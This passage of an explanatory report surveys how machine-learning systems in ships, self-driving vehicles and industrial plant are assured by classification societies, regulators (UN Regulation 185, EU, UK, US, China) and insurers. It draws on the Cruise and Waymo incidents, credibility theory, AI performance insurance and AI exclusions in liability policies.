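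Flag states leave much of the technical work to classification societies. These organisations write rules for the design and upkeep of ships, inspect the ships, and issue certificates on behalf of states that authorise them. Marine insurers also rely on them and usually require a ship to stay "in class", meaning that it still meets its society's rules.

The French classification society Bureau Veritas recommends in its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) that developers submit documents on a system's operation, risks, data, model, validation, monitoring and maintenance. Most of this resembles EASA's learning assurance, but Bureau Veritas also uses four states to describe what should happen as conditions get worse. The table applies these states to a network that uses cameras to spot small boats.

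| State | Condition of the system | On the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Works as intended within its design conditions | All cameras have a clear view |
| Degraded | Partly impaired, but can continue without immediate risk | Spray blocks one camera and the others cover its view |
| Fall-back | Outside its operating limits, but safeguards have reduced the risk | Fog blinds the cameras, so the ship slows and the crew keep watch |
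| Contingency | Outside its limits, and the safeguards have failed | The crew cannot take over, so emergency procedures begin |

The fall-back state leads to a "minimum risk condition", a more realistic aim than complete safety. A ship that stops in a busy channel could drift aground or into the path of another vessel. Developers have to decide in advance what the ship should do in each place, and the network has to detect problems with its own performance early enough for the ship to do it.

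The guidance does not cover language models, cybersecurity or the integration of a machine-learning system into a larger one. The last exclusion matters most for a collision-avoidance system, because a network could meet every recommendation for detecting boats while the autopilot acts on its warnings too late. Bureau Veritas has separate guidance for autonomous ships, so a developer would need to use both and check for anything that neither covers.

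The 2023 recommended practice for AI-enabled systems from the Norwegian society DNV treats the AI as one part of a larger system and organises the assurance around claims supported by evidence, much like a safety case. This makes a late autopilot response easier to find, but the developer has to define more at the start. Bureau Veritas' list is easier for a supplier of a single component to follow.

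Both documents are guidance, so a ship can be in class without anyone having assessed its learned software against either. An insurer that wants to know whether this was done has to ask which systems the classification society examined and what evidence it saw.

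## What regulators of self-driving vehicles accept

Under the European Union's system, called type approval, an authority must test and approve a self-driving vehicle before it can be sold. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator usually steps in only when a problem appears. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley (2026), describes how new United Nations rules are meant to accommodate both systems.

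Approval tests are better at keeping common mistakes off the road than rare ones, which often come to light only in service. If a fault causes a crash once in 10 million miles, a 10,000-mile approval test has about one chance in 1,000 of revealing it. A fleet driving 2 million miles a week will reveal it in about five weeks on average, but only through a crash that may hurt people.

### One set of UN rules in two legal forms

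On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for the first worldwide rules on automated driving systems. The forum added identical requirements to two existing treaties, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald.

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose 62 parties include the EU and Japan. An approval by one country will be valid in the others that apply the regulation. A second version falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes this version as a non-binding template that each country can choose to put into its own law.

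Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months after that unless more than a fifth of the parties (at least 13) object. That many objections are unlikely, because more than half the parties voted in June, all in favour. Manufacturers should be able to seek approval from about the end of January 2027.

The rules cover any system that does all the driving within its operational design domain, including "Level 3" systems, which can ask a person to take over. The manufacturer has to provide four main kinds of evidence:

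- **Safety management.** Auditors examine how the company manages safety, from development until the vehicle leaves service.
- **A safety case.** The company argues that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver.
- **Tests.** The company combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. It must show that the simulation is realistic enough to rely on, and the authority can demand more tests.
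- **Reports from service.** The company monitors its vehicles and reports serious events. Each vehicle must also record safety data in a standard format that investigators can retrieve.

The rules set no maximum crash rate. Sidley quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", which set an aim but don't specify how much evidence is enough. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

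A proposed wording for the UN's guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers choose how to show that a vehicle matches a competent and careful driver, and presumes no method to be better than another. One company might compare crash rates and another might compare reactions in simulated emergencies. This flexibility is sensible because the technology differs so much between companies, but it leaves a lot to the assessor. Since other countries accept the first authority's approval, a lenient assessor in one country could allow a weak system onto roads in many. Switzerland asked whether the authorities that receive an approval would have the same powers as the one that grants it, and Britain's representative replied that the provision in question applied only to the granting authority.

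The UN group is already considering amendments. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed that companies prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In December 2025, for example, a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco, and many Waymo taxis stopped in the streets and added to the congestion.

### Set tests for a narrow task

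The EU has approved driverless vehicles under its own rules since 2022, but it limits most types to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space at no more than 30 km/h.

These rules are more detailed than the UN regulation about how the car must drive. The car must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. Testers put a small object in its way behind a curve, at the top and bottom of a ramp, and in the middle of a parking space. They also move an object across its path with little warning. The approval authority sets the pass marks and can add scenarios.

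Even in these tests, the manufacturer specifies the size of the test object. The object represents the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a car can detect a standing child but not a toddler sitting on the ground, the standard test could use the standing child, and the car could pass. An authority that wants to know whether the car detects a sitting toddler has to ask for an extra test.

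Fixed tests are practical in a car park because the car moves slowly and few kinds of event are likely. But a company could train its system on the published scenarios, so an authority learns more by varying the details without warning.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to pass a "self-driving test" before the government authorises it. The vehicle must be designed to drive without a person controlling or monitoring it, and must be able to do so safely and legally. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* explains that ministers must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles when applying this test. They must also use the statement each year to assess how authorised vehicles have performed.

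The Act sets two aims for the principles. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and they should make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving. This is a higher standard than the average driver meets, since the average driver is sometimes tired or distracted.

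Safe driving depends on speed as well as reactions. If a person steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, a human driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard will hit them at about 48 km/h. A computer that reacts in half a second will hit them at about 32 km/h. But a careful driver who had already slowed to 30 km/h because of the van would stop in time, even with the one-second reaction. A company that compares only reactions will conclude that its car is better than a human driver, although it drove worse than a careful one.

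The draft statement, published in June 2026, turns the standard into ten principles. National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026) gives their wording. For example, a vehicle should predict hazards and respond proactively, adapt to road and weather conditions, and keep within its design limits. An assessor can test the first of these by parking a van at the roadside and checking whether the car slows before anyone appears.

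Two principles deal with weaknesses in average figures. One is that a vehicle should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. A fleet that halves injuries overall but injures more wheelchair users could meet the Act's second aim and still fail this principle. The other is that comparisons with human drivers should use data from comparable places and be sufficiently representative of Great Britain. A good record on the wide streets of Phoenix would therefore need support from British evidence.

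The principles make the standard more testable but do not set pass marks, such as how much the car should slow beside the van or how many times it must do so. In its response, *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), the technology trade body techUK supports using behaviours instead of numerical targets but asks for further guidance. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers at the firm Stewarts, object to softer phrases. They argue that being "considerate around" vulnerable people sounds weaker than driving carefully and competently.

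The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). Meanwhile, companies can apply to run self-driving taxis and buses under a pilot scheme. The Department for Transport's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026) says these services need a government safety assessment and the consent of the local transport authority.

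### China's permits and planned standard

In China, carmakers need a permit for each Level 3 model they sell. The industry ministry issued its first two permits in December 2025. One covered a Changan car in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h, and the other covered an Arcfox car at up to 80 km/h, both on designated roads. Cities license driverless taxis separately.

A mandatory national standard is meant to replace some of this case-by-case control. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard will build on the UN rules and add more detailed requirements for Level 3 and for Level 4, in which the system does not depend on a person to take over. It will also require more training and information for users, to prevent misuse. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (Wang, 2026) reports that in June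 2026 officials had finished the draft and were seeking approval, and that the standard includes standardised test scenarios. China is therefore likely to give manufacturers less freedom than the UN does in choosing how to demonstrate safety.

### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. These cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none tests how well an automated system drives. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has been reviewing standards that assume a human driver. Its *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) asks for views on a study of 81 of them, and its *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) proposes changes to the one on gear selection. Such changes make it easier to sell a car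 without a steering wheel or gear lever, but they don't add a test of how well the car drives itself.

The United States voted for the UN rules and is now expected to consider adopting them. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country can decline if it gives its reasons in writing. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations. One obstacle is that federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, while a safety case depends heavily on an assessor's judgement. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace many state rules with a federal framework.

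For now, federal regulators act mostly after vehicles are on the road. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The version that took effect in June 2025 gives them five days to report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or deploy an airbag. NHTSA can investigate a pattern of crashes and press for a recall. A company that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and then repair the vehicles free of charge. For a driverless taxi, the repair is usually a software update sent wirelessly.

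States decide who may operate on their roads, and some require much more than others. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. A second agency licenses companies to carry passengers. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before then, police could not issue a ticket if the car had no driver. The notices should give the DMV a record of traffic violations that did not lead to a crash.

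### Cruise and the missing seconds

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, which triggered a rule to pull over. The taxi then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it, seriously injuring her.

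Cruise met officials the next day. The DMV said that the company showed it video only up to the vehicle's first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, later reported that staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings, but that poor internet connections interrupted it and nobody mentioned the dragging. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the vehicles were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

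Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November to change how their software responds after a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar event with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A 5-million-mile test would have between about a 5% and 39% chance of encountering such an event, so testing by distance could easily have missed the problem. An engineer could have found it by asking what the car should do if someone is underneath it.

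Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December. A regulator that relies on correcting problems after vehicles are in use needs accurate reports from the company it may have to punish. The UN requirement for a retrievable data record should help, because investigators can compare the company's account with the data recorded by the vehicle.

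### Waymo and the school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing, with some exceptions for divided roads. In September 2025, someone filmed a Waymo taxi in Atlanta driving around a stopped bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles since the school year began in August, citing footage from its bus cameras. In one case, the car passed the bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

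Waymo finished updating its software by 17 November. The district reported violations after Waymo said it had made changes, and asked the company to stop operating near schools when children were boarding or leaving buses. Waymo declined. In December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, with the November update as the official remedy. Further violations followed, and by January 2026 the district had counted more than 20. That month, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, opened its own investigation.

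The recurrence shows that a few days without a violation are weak evidence that a fix works. If the old software illegally passed one stopped bus in 100, it would still have about a 60% chance of handling all of the next 50 correctly. By the zero-failure rule, Waymo would need 299 varied encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the new rate was below one in 100. It could stage or simulate these encounters before releasing the update, instead of waiting for encounters with real children.

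Waymo's taxis had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, as described earlier, and none of the reported passes injured anyone. This record did not excuse the violations, for two good reasons.

Traffic law makes no exception for a good safety record, so a person who has driven safely for thirty years must still stop where the law requires it. Britain's self-driving test likewise requires a vehicle to travel both safely and legally.

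The other reason is that an average can hide a fault that engineers could correct. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, 20 passes would add an expected 0.02 injuries, too few to notice among the roughly 183 injury crashes in Waymo's record. The crash rate would not reveal the fault until a child was hurt. Counting violations reveals it much earlier and shows developers exactly which behaviour to fix.

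Averages still matter when deciding how strongly a regulator should respond. Waymo's published rates imply about three more injury crashes for every million miles that its passengers travel with human drivers instead, so suspending the whole fleet for months could cause more injuries than it prevented. This is a good argument against a long general suspension but a weak one against the district's request, which covered only certain places and times.

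In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. The taxi had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and the child had minor injuries. Waymo estimated from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. Reacting quickly is only part of being cautious, because a careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with.

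### Who checks an update

A software update can change how thousands of vehicles drive overnight, so how long an approval remains meaningful depends on the rules for updates. In Europe and other places that use type approval, UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have an audited process for updates and to identify the software version in each vehicle. They must check whether an update affects anything the authority approved and, if it does, get the authority's agreement before releasing it. The new UN rules also require manufacturers to keep monitoring the system in service.

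In China, carmakers must register updates with the industry ministry and get its approval for changes to automated driving functions. American companies can release updates without federal approval, but if an update corrects a safety defect, they must declare a recall, even when every vehicle already has the new software.

Advance approval can prevent a harmful update, but it can also delay an urgent correction. Waymo installed its school-bus update across the fleet within weeks, and a slow approval would have kept vehicles running the old software for longer. A sensible compromise would be for companies to release urgent restrictions immediately, such as avoiding school streets at certain hours, while an authority checks larger changes to the driving software.

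### Documents, driving or both

No major authority relies on documents alone. Authorities differ in how much they rely on documents before a vehicle enters use, and in whether an official judges its driving before or after it operates around the public.

| Regime | Before public use | During use | What it mainly judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (expected January 2027) | Audit, safety case and tests | Monitoring and reports | Both, with most weight on documents |
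| EU rules for valet parking | Documents and set driving tests | Monitoring and reports | Both, with set tests of the driving |
| Britain (principles still in draft) | Authorisation against the careful and competent standard | Annual assessment and enforcement | Both, with behaviour as the standard |
| US federal rules | The manufacturer's own certification of equipment | Crash reports, investigations and recalls | Driving, after release |
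| California | Permits based on the company's application and test record | Police notices and permit suspension | Both |
| China (national standard awaiting approval) | Permission for each model, with standardised tests planned | Control of updates, and recalls | Both, with more detailed tests planned |

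## What insurers rely on

Insurers have a strong reason to weigh the evidence carefully because they must set a price for a vehicle's risk and lose money if that price is too low. A regulator can approve a vehicle without quantifying its risk. Insurers' interest is narrower than a regulator's, though, because they pay only for harm that leads to a claim. Waymo's reported school-bus violations injured nobody, so a record of injury claims would not include them.

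### Frequency, size and uncertainty

An insurer starts with how often claims occur and how much they cost on average. *Credibility*, a textbook chapter for actuaries (Mahler and Dean, 2001), gives the example of 200 cars with claims totalling $80,000 in a year. The expected cost is $400 per car, which could come from one claim for every ten cars at an average of $4,000. The insurer then adds its expenses, a profit and a margin in case the estimate is wrong.

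When an insurer has little loss history, the margin can be larger than the rest of the price. If a furnace explosion would cost $20 million, the expected loss is $20,000 a year if it happens once in 1,000 years and $200,000 a year if it happens once in 100 years. An insurer that cannot tell which frequency is right will probably charge closer to the higher figure or turn the business down.

Actuaries have a traditional rule for how much history is enough. The number of claims varies by chance from year to year, and if the claims are independent and the expected number is *n*, the standard deviation is √*n*. The result falls within 1.645 standard deviations of the expected number about 90% of the time. For that range to be no wider than 5% either way:

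0.05*n* ≥ 1.645√*n*, which gives *n* ≥ (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

With 1,082 claims, an actuary gives the record "full credibility" and bases the frequency estimate on it alone. Mahler and Dean acknowledge that choosing 5% and 90% is a matter of judgement. Accepting an error of 10% would reduce the requirement to 271 claims. Estimating the total cost takes more claims, because claim sizes also vary. If their standard deviation is three times the average, the requirement rises tenfold to about 10,820.

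When a customer has too few claims for the actuary to rely on their record alone, the actuary blends it with other information, such as the average for similar customers. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Chapter 9 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the usual rule, in which a record with *n* claims gets a weight of √(*n*/1,082).

Motor insurers can easily meet the full standard for human drivers. If each driver has one accident every five years, as in one of Mahler and Dean's examples, about 5,400 drivers will produce 1,082 accidents in a year. Major refinery explosions are far too rare for insurers to meet the same standard. If 700 refineries each had a one in 1,000 chance of a major explosion every year, 1,082 explosions would take more than 1,500 years. A record of three explosions would get a weight of about 5% in the estimate, and the other 95% would have to come from other information.

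### What plant insurers inspect

For a refinery, much of that other information comes from engineers. Before insuring a large plant, a property insurer normally sends its own engineers or consultants to survey it, much as marine insurers rely on surveys by classification societies. The plant surveyors examine the condition of the equipment, the maintenance records, the procedures for permits and changes, and how independent the shutdown systems are and how they are tested. They also estimate the largest loss a single event could cause.

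Insurers generally keep their underwriting rules private, and there seems to be no published scale for how much a neural network raises or lowers a refinery's premium, but the usual survey suggests what an insurer would want to know. In the earlier furnace example, the network's extra demands on the trip could raise the accident rate from one in 1,000 years to one in 20 years. With a $20 million loss, the expected cost would rise from $20,000 to $1 million a year. A surveyor would therefore learn more from the log of trip demands and the trip's test records than from the network's average accuracy.

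The surveyor would also need to know who can retrain the network and whether the operators can run the furnace without it. Even good answers to these procedural questions would not establish an accident rate, but an insurer can use them to distinguish between two plants that have both gone twenty years without an explosion.

### Eleven claims in 25.3 million miles

Driverless taxis have produced enough claims for a direct comparison with human drivers. In December 2024, Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, released a study of liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. According to Waymo (2024), the baseline for human drivers came from more than 500,000 claims and over 200 billion miles of driving.

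The table gives the results. The expected claims and intervals are calculated from the published counts and percentages, with the human baseline treated as exact.

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | About 75 | 88% | 77% to 95% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | About 25 | 92% | 71% to 99% |

Because some human drivers have older cars, the study also compared Waymo's taxis with recent human-driven models that have driver-assistance features such as automatic braking. Waymo's taxis had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these cars, so newer equipment accounts for very little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

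Liability claims are also a better measure of fault than crash counts, because other people file them mainly when they believe the taxi was responsible. But the study was not independent of Waymo. Four of its six authors had also worked on the company's crash study of 7.1 million miles. It also included only two injury claims, too few to estimate the average cost of an injury reliably. One lifelong injury can cost an insurer more than dozens of minor claims, so a 92% drop in the number of injury claims does not justify a 92% lower premium.

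If claims continued at the same rate, Waymo would have had about 118 claims over the 271.3 million miles it had driven by the end of June 2026. The traditional rule would give that record a weight of only 33%. Human drivers would have had about 1,070 claims over the same distance, almost enough for full credibility. A safer fleet therefore takes longer to qualify for a price based entirely on its own record. Still, 118 claims would be enough to estimate the claim frequency to within about 15% at 90% confidence, and an insurer can allow for that uncertainty with a modest margin.

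### New cities and new software

That calculation treats the fleet as a single, unchanging risk. Jang's preprint *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) examines what happens when an insurer has to price each city separately. Jang used 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the US vehicle regulator between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles.

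Jang first applied a method called Bühlmann–Straub credibility. It compares how much crash rates differ between cities with how much they vary within a city. A city's own record earns this weight:

*Z* = miles / (miles + *K*)

*K* is larger when crash rates vary a lot within each city and smaller when the cities' underlying rates differ a lot from one another. In Jang's data, *K* is about 56 million miles. Any weight not given to a city's own rate goes to the average for all four cities, 5.59 crashes per million miles.

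| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on the city's own record | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 46% | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 39% | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 32% | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 12% | 6.12 |

Even in Phoenix, more than half the estimate comes from the shared average. A city's own record would get a weight of 90% only after the fleet had driven about 500 million miles there.

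A new city has no record, so Jang relies more on data from cities with similar roads, pedestrians and crash histories. For Boston, which most resembles San Francisco, the forecast is 1.18 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 8.28. An insurer could not set a useful price from a range that wide. The central figure also looks too low, since none of the four cities had a rate below 2.90. A likely reason is that Jang's formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, that effect multiplies the rate by about six for the version involved in nearly all the crashes.

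Jang also tested whether the similarity measure could predict each of the four cities from the other three. It did no better than a simpler model that treated all cities as equally alike. In simulations where similarity did matter, Jang found that it would take about twelve cities to reliably detect the measure's advantage over another simple method.

The effect of updates is even harder to price from public data. The crash reports distinguish only three software versions, and about 99% of the reports list the same one. An insurer with access to the company's mileage and release records could estimate the effect much better. It would also need data on claims instead of crashes, because the regulator's file includes crashes that were someone else's fault. The crash rate in Jang's data is about thirteen times the claim rate in the Swiss Re study, which Jang still uses as the reference for liability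 claims.

### Who pays first in Britain

An insurer's price also depends on whether it can pass the cost to someone else. In Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must first compensate the people injured, including the person in the driver's seat. They have to show that the vehicle caused the harm, but they do not have to prove negligence or find the fault in the software.

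The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It does not have to pay the person in charge of the car if that person's negligence in letting the car drive itself was the sole cause of the accident. A policy can also exclude or limit payment to an insured owner who failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

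This spares the victim a long technical dispute and leaves the insurer to deal with it. Without the vehicle's data, the insurer may be unable to show what went wrong, and its future prices will have to cover losses the manufacturer should have paid.

### Insurance against an AI's mistakes

Some insurers cover poor performance by AI systems. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold such policies since 2018 under the name aiSure. An AI supplier can use one to back a guarantee to its customers, or a company can insure the AI it uses.

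Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-step assessment. The insurer first reviews how the developers built the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data or poor control of updates. It then uses past results to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. The model's quality and stability determine the premium, which therefore depends on both process evidence and measured performance.

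Slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish two kinds of change that can make the estimate inaccurate. In "covariate shift", the inputs change, such as when a refinery receives a richer fuel gas. In "concept drift", the right answer for the same inputs changes, such as when a furnace needs a different fuel setting because its tubes are fouled.

There is no standard guaranteed error rate. Mosaic, an insurer that works with Munich Re, offers up to €15 million of cover that pays out when a model misses an agreed accuracy target. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, told The Royal Gazette that the target is "defined individually for each risk".

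A model that inspects 10,000 solar panels a year might normally miss a fault in 1% of them and carry a guarantee that it will miss no more than 2%. If the errors are independent, it will miss about 100 faults a year, give or take 20, and will practically never exceed 200 by chance. The insurer is therefore covering the possibility that the 1% estimate was wrong or that conditions have changed. If dirt on the cameras raises the error rate to 3%, the model will miss 300 faults, and a policy that pays €500 for each miss above the limit would pay €50,000.

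Other policies pay out under different conditions. For a bank that values property with AI, Munich Re offers to pay for mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. A summary of an interview on the podcast Data Science Conversations mentions a 100% accuracy guarantee for detecting faults in solar panels. Such a guarantee can cover a model that sometimes errs. In Munich Re's own example, a supplier promises its model will catch every fraud, and the insurer pays for each one it misses.

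The customers listed on Munich Re's *aiSure* page are mostly in lending, fraud prevention and cybersecurity. SeismicAI, whose system gives early warning of earthquakes, is the closest to a safety use. Carrier Management (2022) describes a guarantee on estimates of electric-car battery health, and Munich Re suggests that a carmaker could insure AI used for final quality checks. None of these examples involves AI that controls a refinery or drives a car.

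Munich Re describes the cover as suited to "high frequency, low severity events". A furnace trip has the opposite profile. Its failure would be very expensive, and it is needed only about once a year, so an insurer would have too little past performance to estimate the risk. Even if an insurer offered a policy, the payout would compensate for an explosion without making one less likely.

### One error, many claims

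Insurers can usually rely on their customers not all having losses at the same time. An insurer covering 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss every year, expects 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the losses are independent, it will rarely receive more than 130 claims. If the losses instead come from an AI model that all the businesses use, and it fails for all of them together about once every 100 years, the average cost is still $100 million a year. But the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year of the failure.

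Losses are correlated when a single fault causes many of them at once. The AI Central newsletter article *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. He worries instead about a fault in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims at the same time. Chubb, a large insurer, warns that correlated losses can also occur within one company, when an AI system repeats a mistake across thousands of decisions.

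Correlation also weakens the 1,082-claim rule, which assumes that claims are independent. If each software fault causes ten crashes, the insurer needs about 10,820 claims for the same precision. Driverless fleets have this problem because an update can put the same fault in every car, as Waymo's recall of 3,067 vehicles showed. Refineries that buy the same furnace controller can also share faults, but separate automatic shutdown systems that don't use AI should prevent most of the shared errors from causing explosions.

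### Permission to exclude AI

Some insurers want to exclude AI from ordinary policies, partly because they fear correlated losses. AI Central reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from standard corporate liability policies. If regulators agree, a customer's cover changes only when the insurer adds the exclusion to their policy. AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately.

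Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for most American commercial insurers, published exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Form CG 40 47 excludes both bodily injury and advertising injury, such as defamation in an advertisement, while CG 40 48 excludes only advertising injury. Insurers can adopt either form or neither, so a business has to check its own policy at renewal.

Generative AI produces content such as text and images. A network that sets a fuel valve or recognises pedestrians is not generative in the usual sense, so these forms should not normally affect it. Insurers and policyholders may still dispute this, because AI Central reads Verisk's definition as broad enough to include automated decision-making tools. WR Berkley's proposed wording is much broader and would exclude claims from "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would include the furnace network.

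The forms also apply to general liability insurance, which mainly covers harm to other people. Businesses normally insure their own plant and vehicles separately. A refinery may be more likely to have a claim refused because it used AI in its paperwork than because it used AI in its controls. If a language model drafts a faulty maintenance instruction and a visitor is hurt as a result, an insurer that has added CG 40 47 to the policy might refuse the claim.

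Other insurers are adding cover. In March 2026, Munich Re's HSB division launched a policy for small and medium businesses that includes injuries caused by AI-controlled physical systems. HSB's example is a heating and cooling system that creates a slip hazard, a much less severe risk than a refinery explosion. QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act, but only for customers that can show they comply with the Act's governance rules, so this cover depends on evidence of procedures.

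### Monitoring in place of a loss history

An article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, suggests that continuous monitoring could substitute for missing loss history. An insurer would receive data on an AI system's errors, updates and human overrides throughout the year, instead of relying on a questionnaire at renewal. The article promotes the insurance practice of the law firm Browne Jacobson and quotes Nik Kairinos, chief executive of Raids AI, on why insurers need monitoring. Vendors would benefit if insurers required monitoring, and the article notes that they market it as a "safety net".

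Monitoring can supply data sooner. If a furnace network causes five trip demands a year, an insurer can estimate that rate to within about 30%, at 90% confidence, from six years of records, whereas waiting for explosions would take centuries. The records would also show which version was running and whether the operators had ignored earlier warnings.

But the insurer still has to convert those events into losses. For the furnace, it needs the probability that the trip fails and the cost of an explosion, and counting demands on the trip provides neither. For a fleet, it might use the ratio of about thirteen reported crashes to each liability claim. If an update eliminated minor bumps but not serious crashes, the number of crashes could fall sharply while the cost of claims hardly changed. To correct the ratio, the insurer would need new claims data, but monitoring was supposed to replace that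 loss history.

Monitoring is more convincing as a condition of cover. An insurer could require a company to report updates, and could raise the price or suspend cover if the error rate passes an agreed limit. The Mondaq article predicts that this would also create disputes, because an insurer could use gaps in the logs or an unanswered alert as grounds to refuse a claim. A refinery that agreed to such terms would need to know in advance which alerts it must act on, and how quickly.
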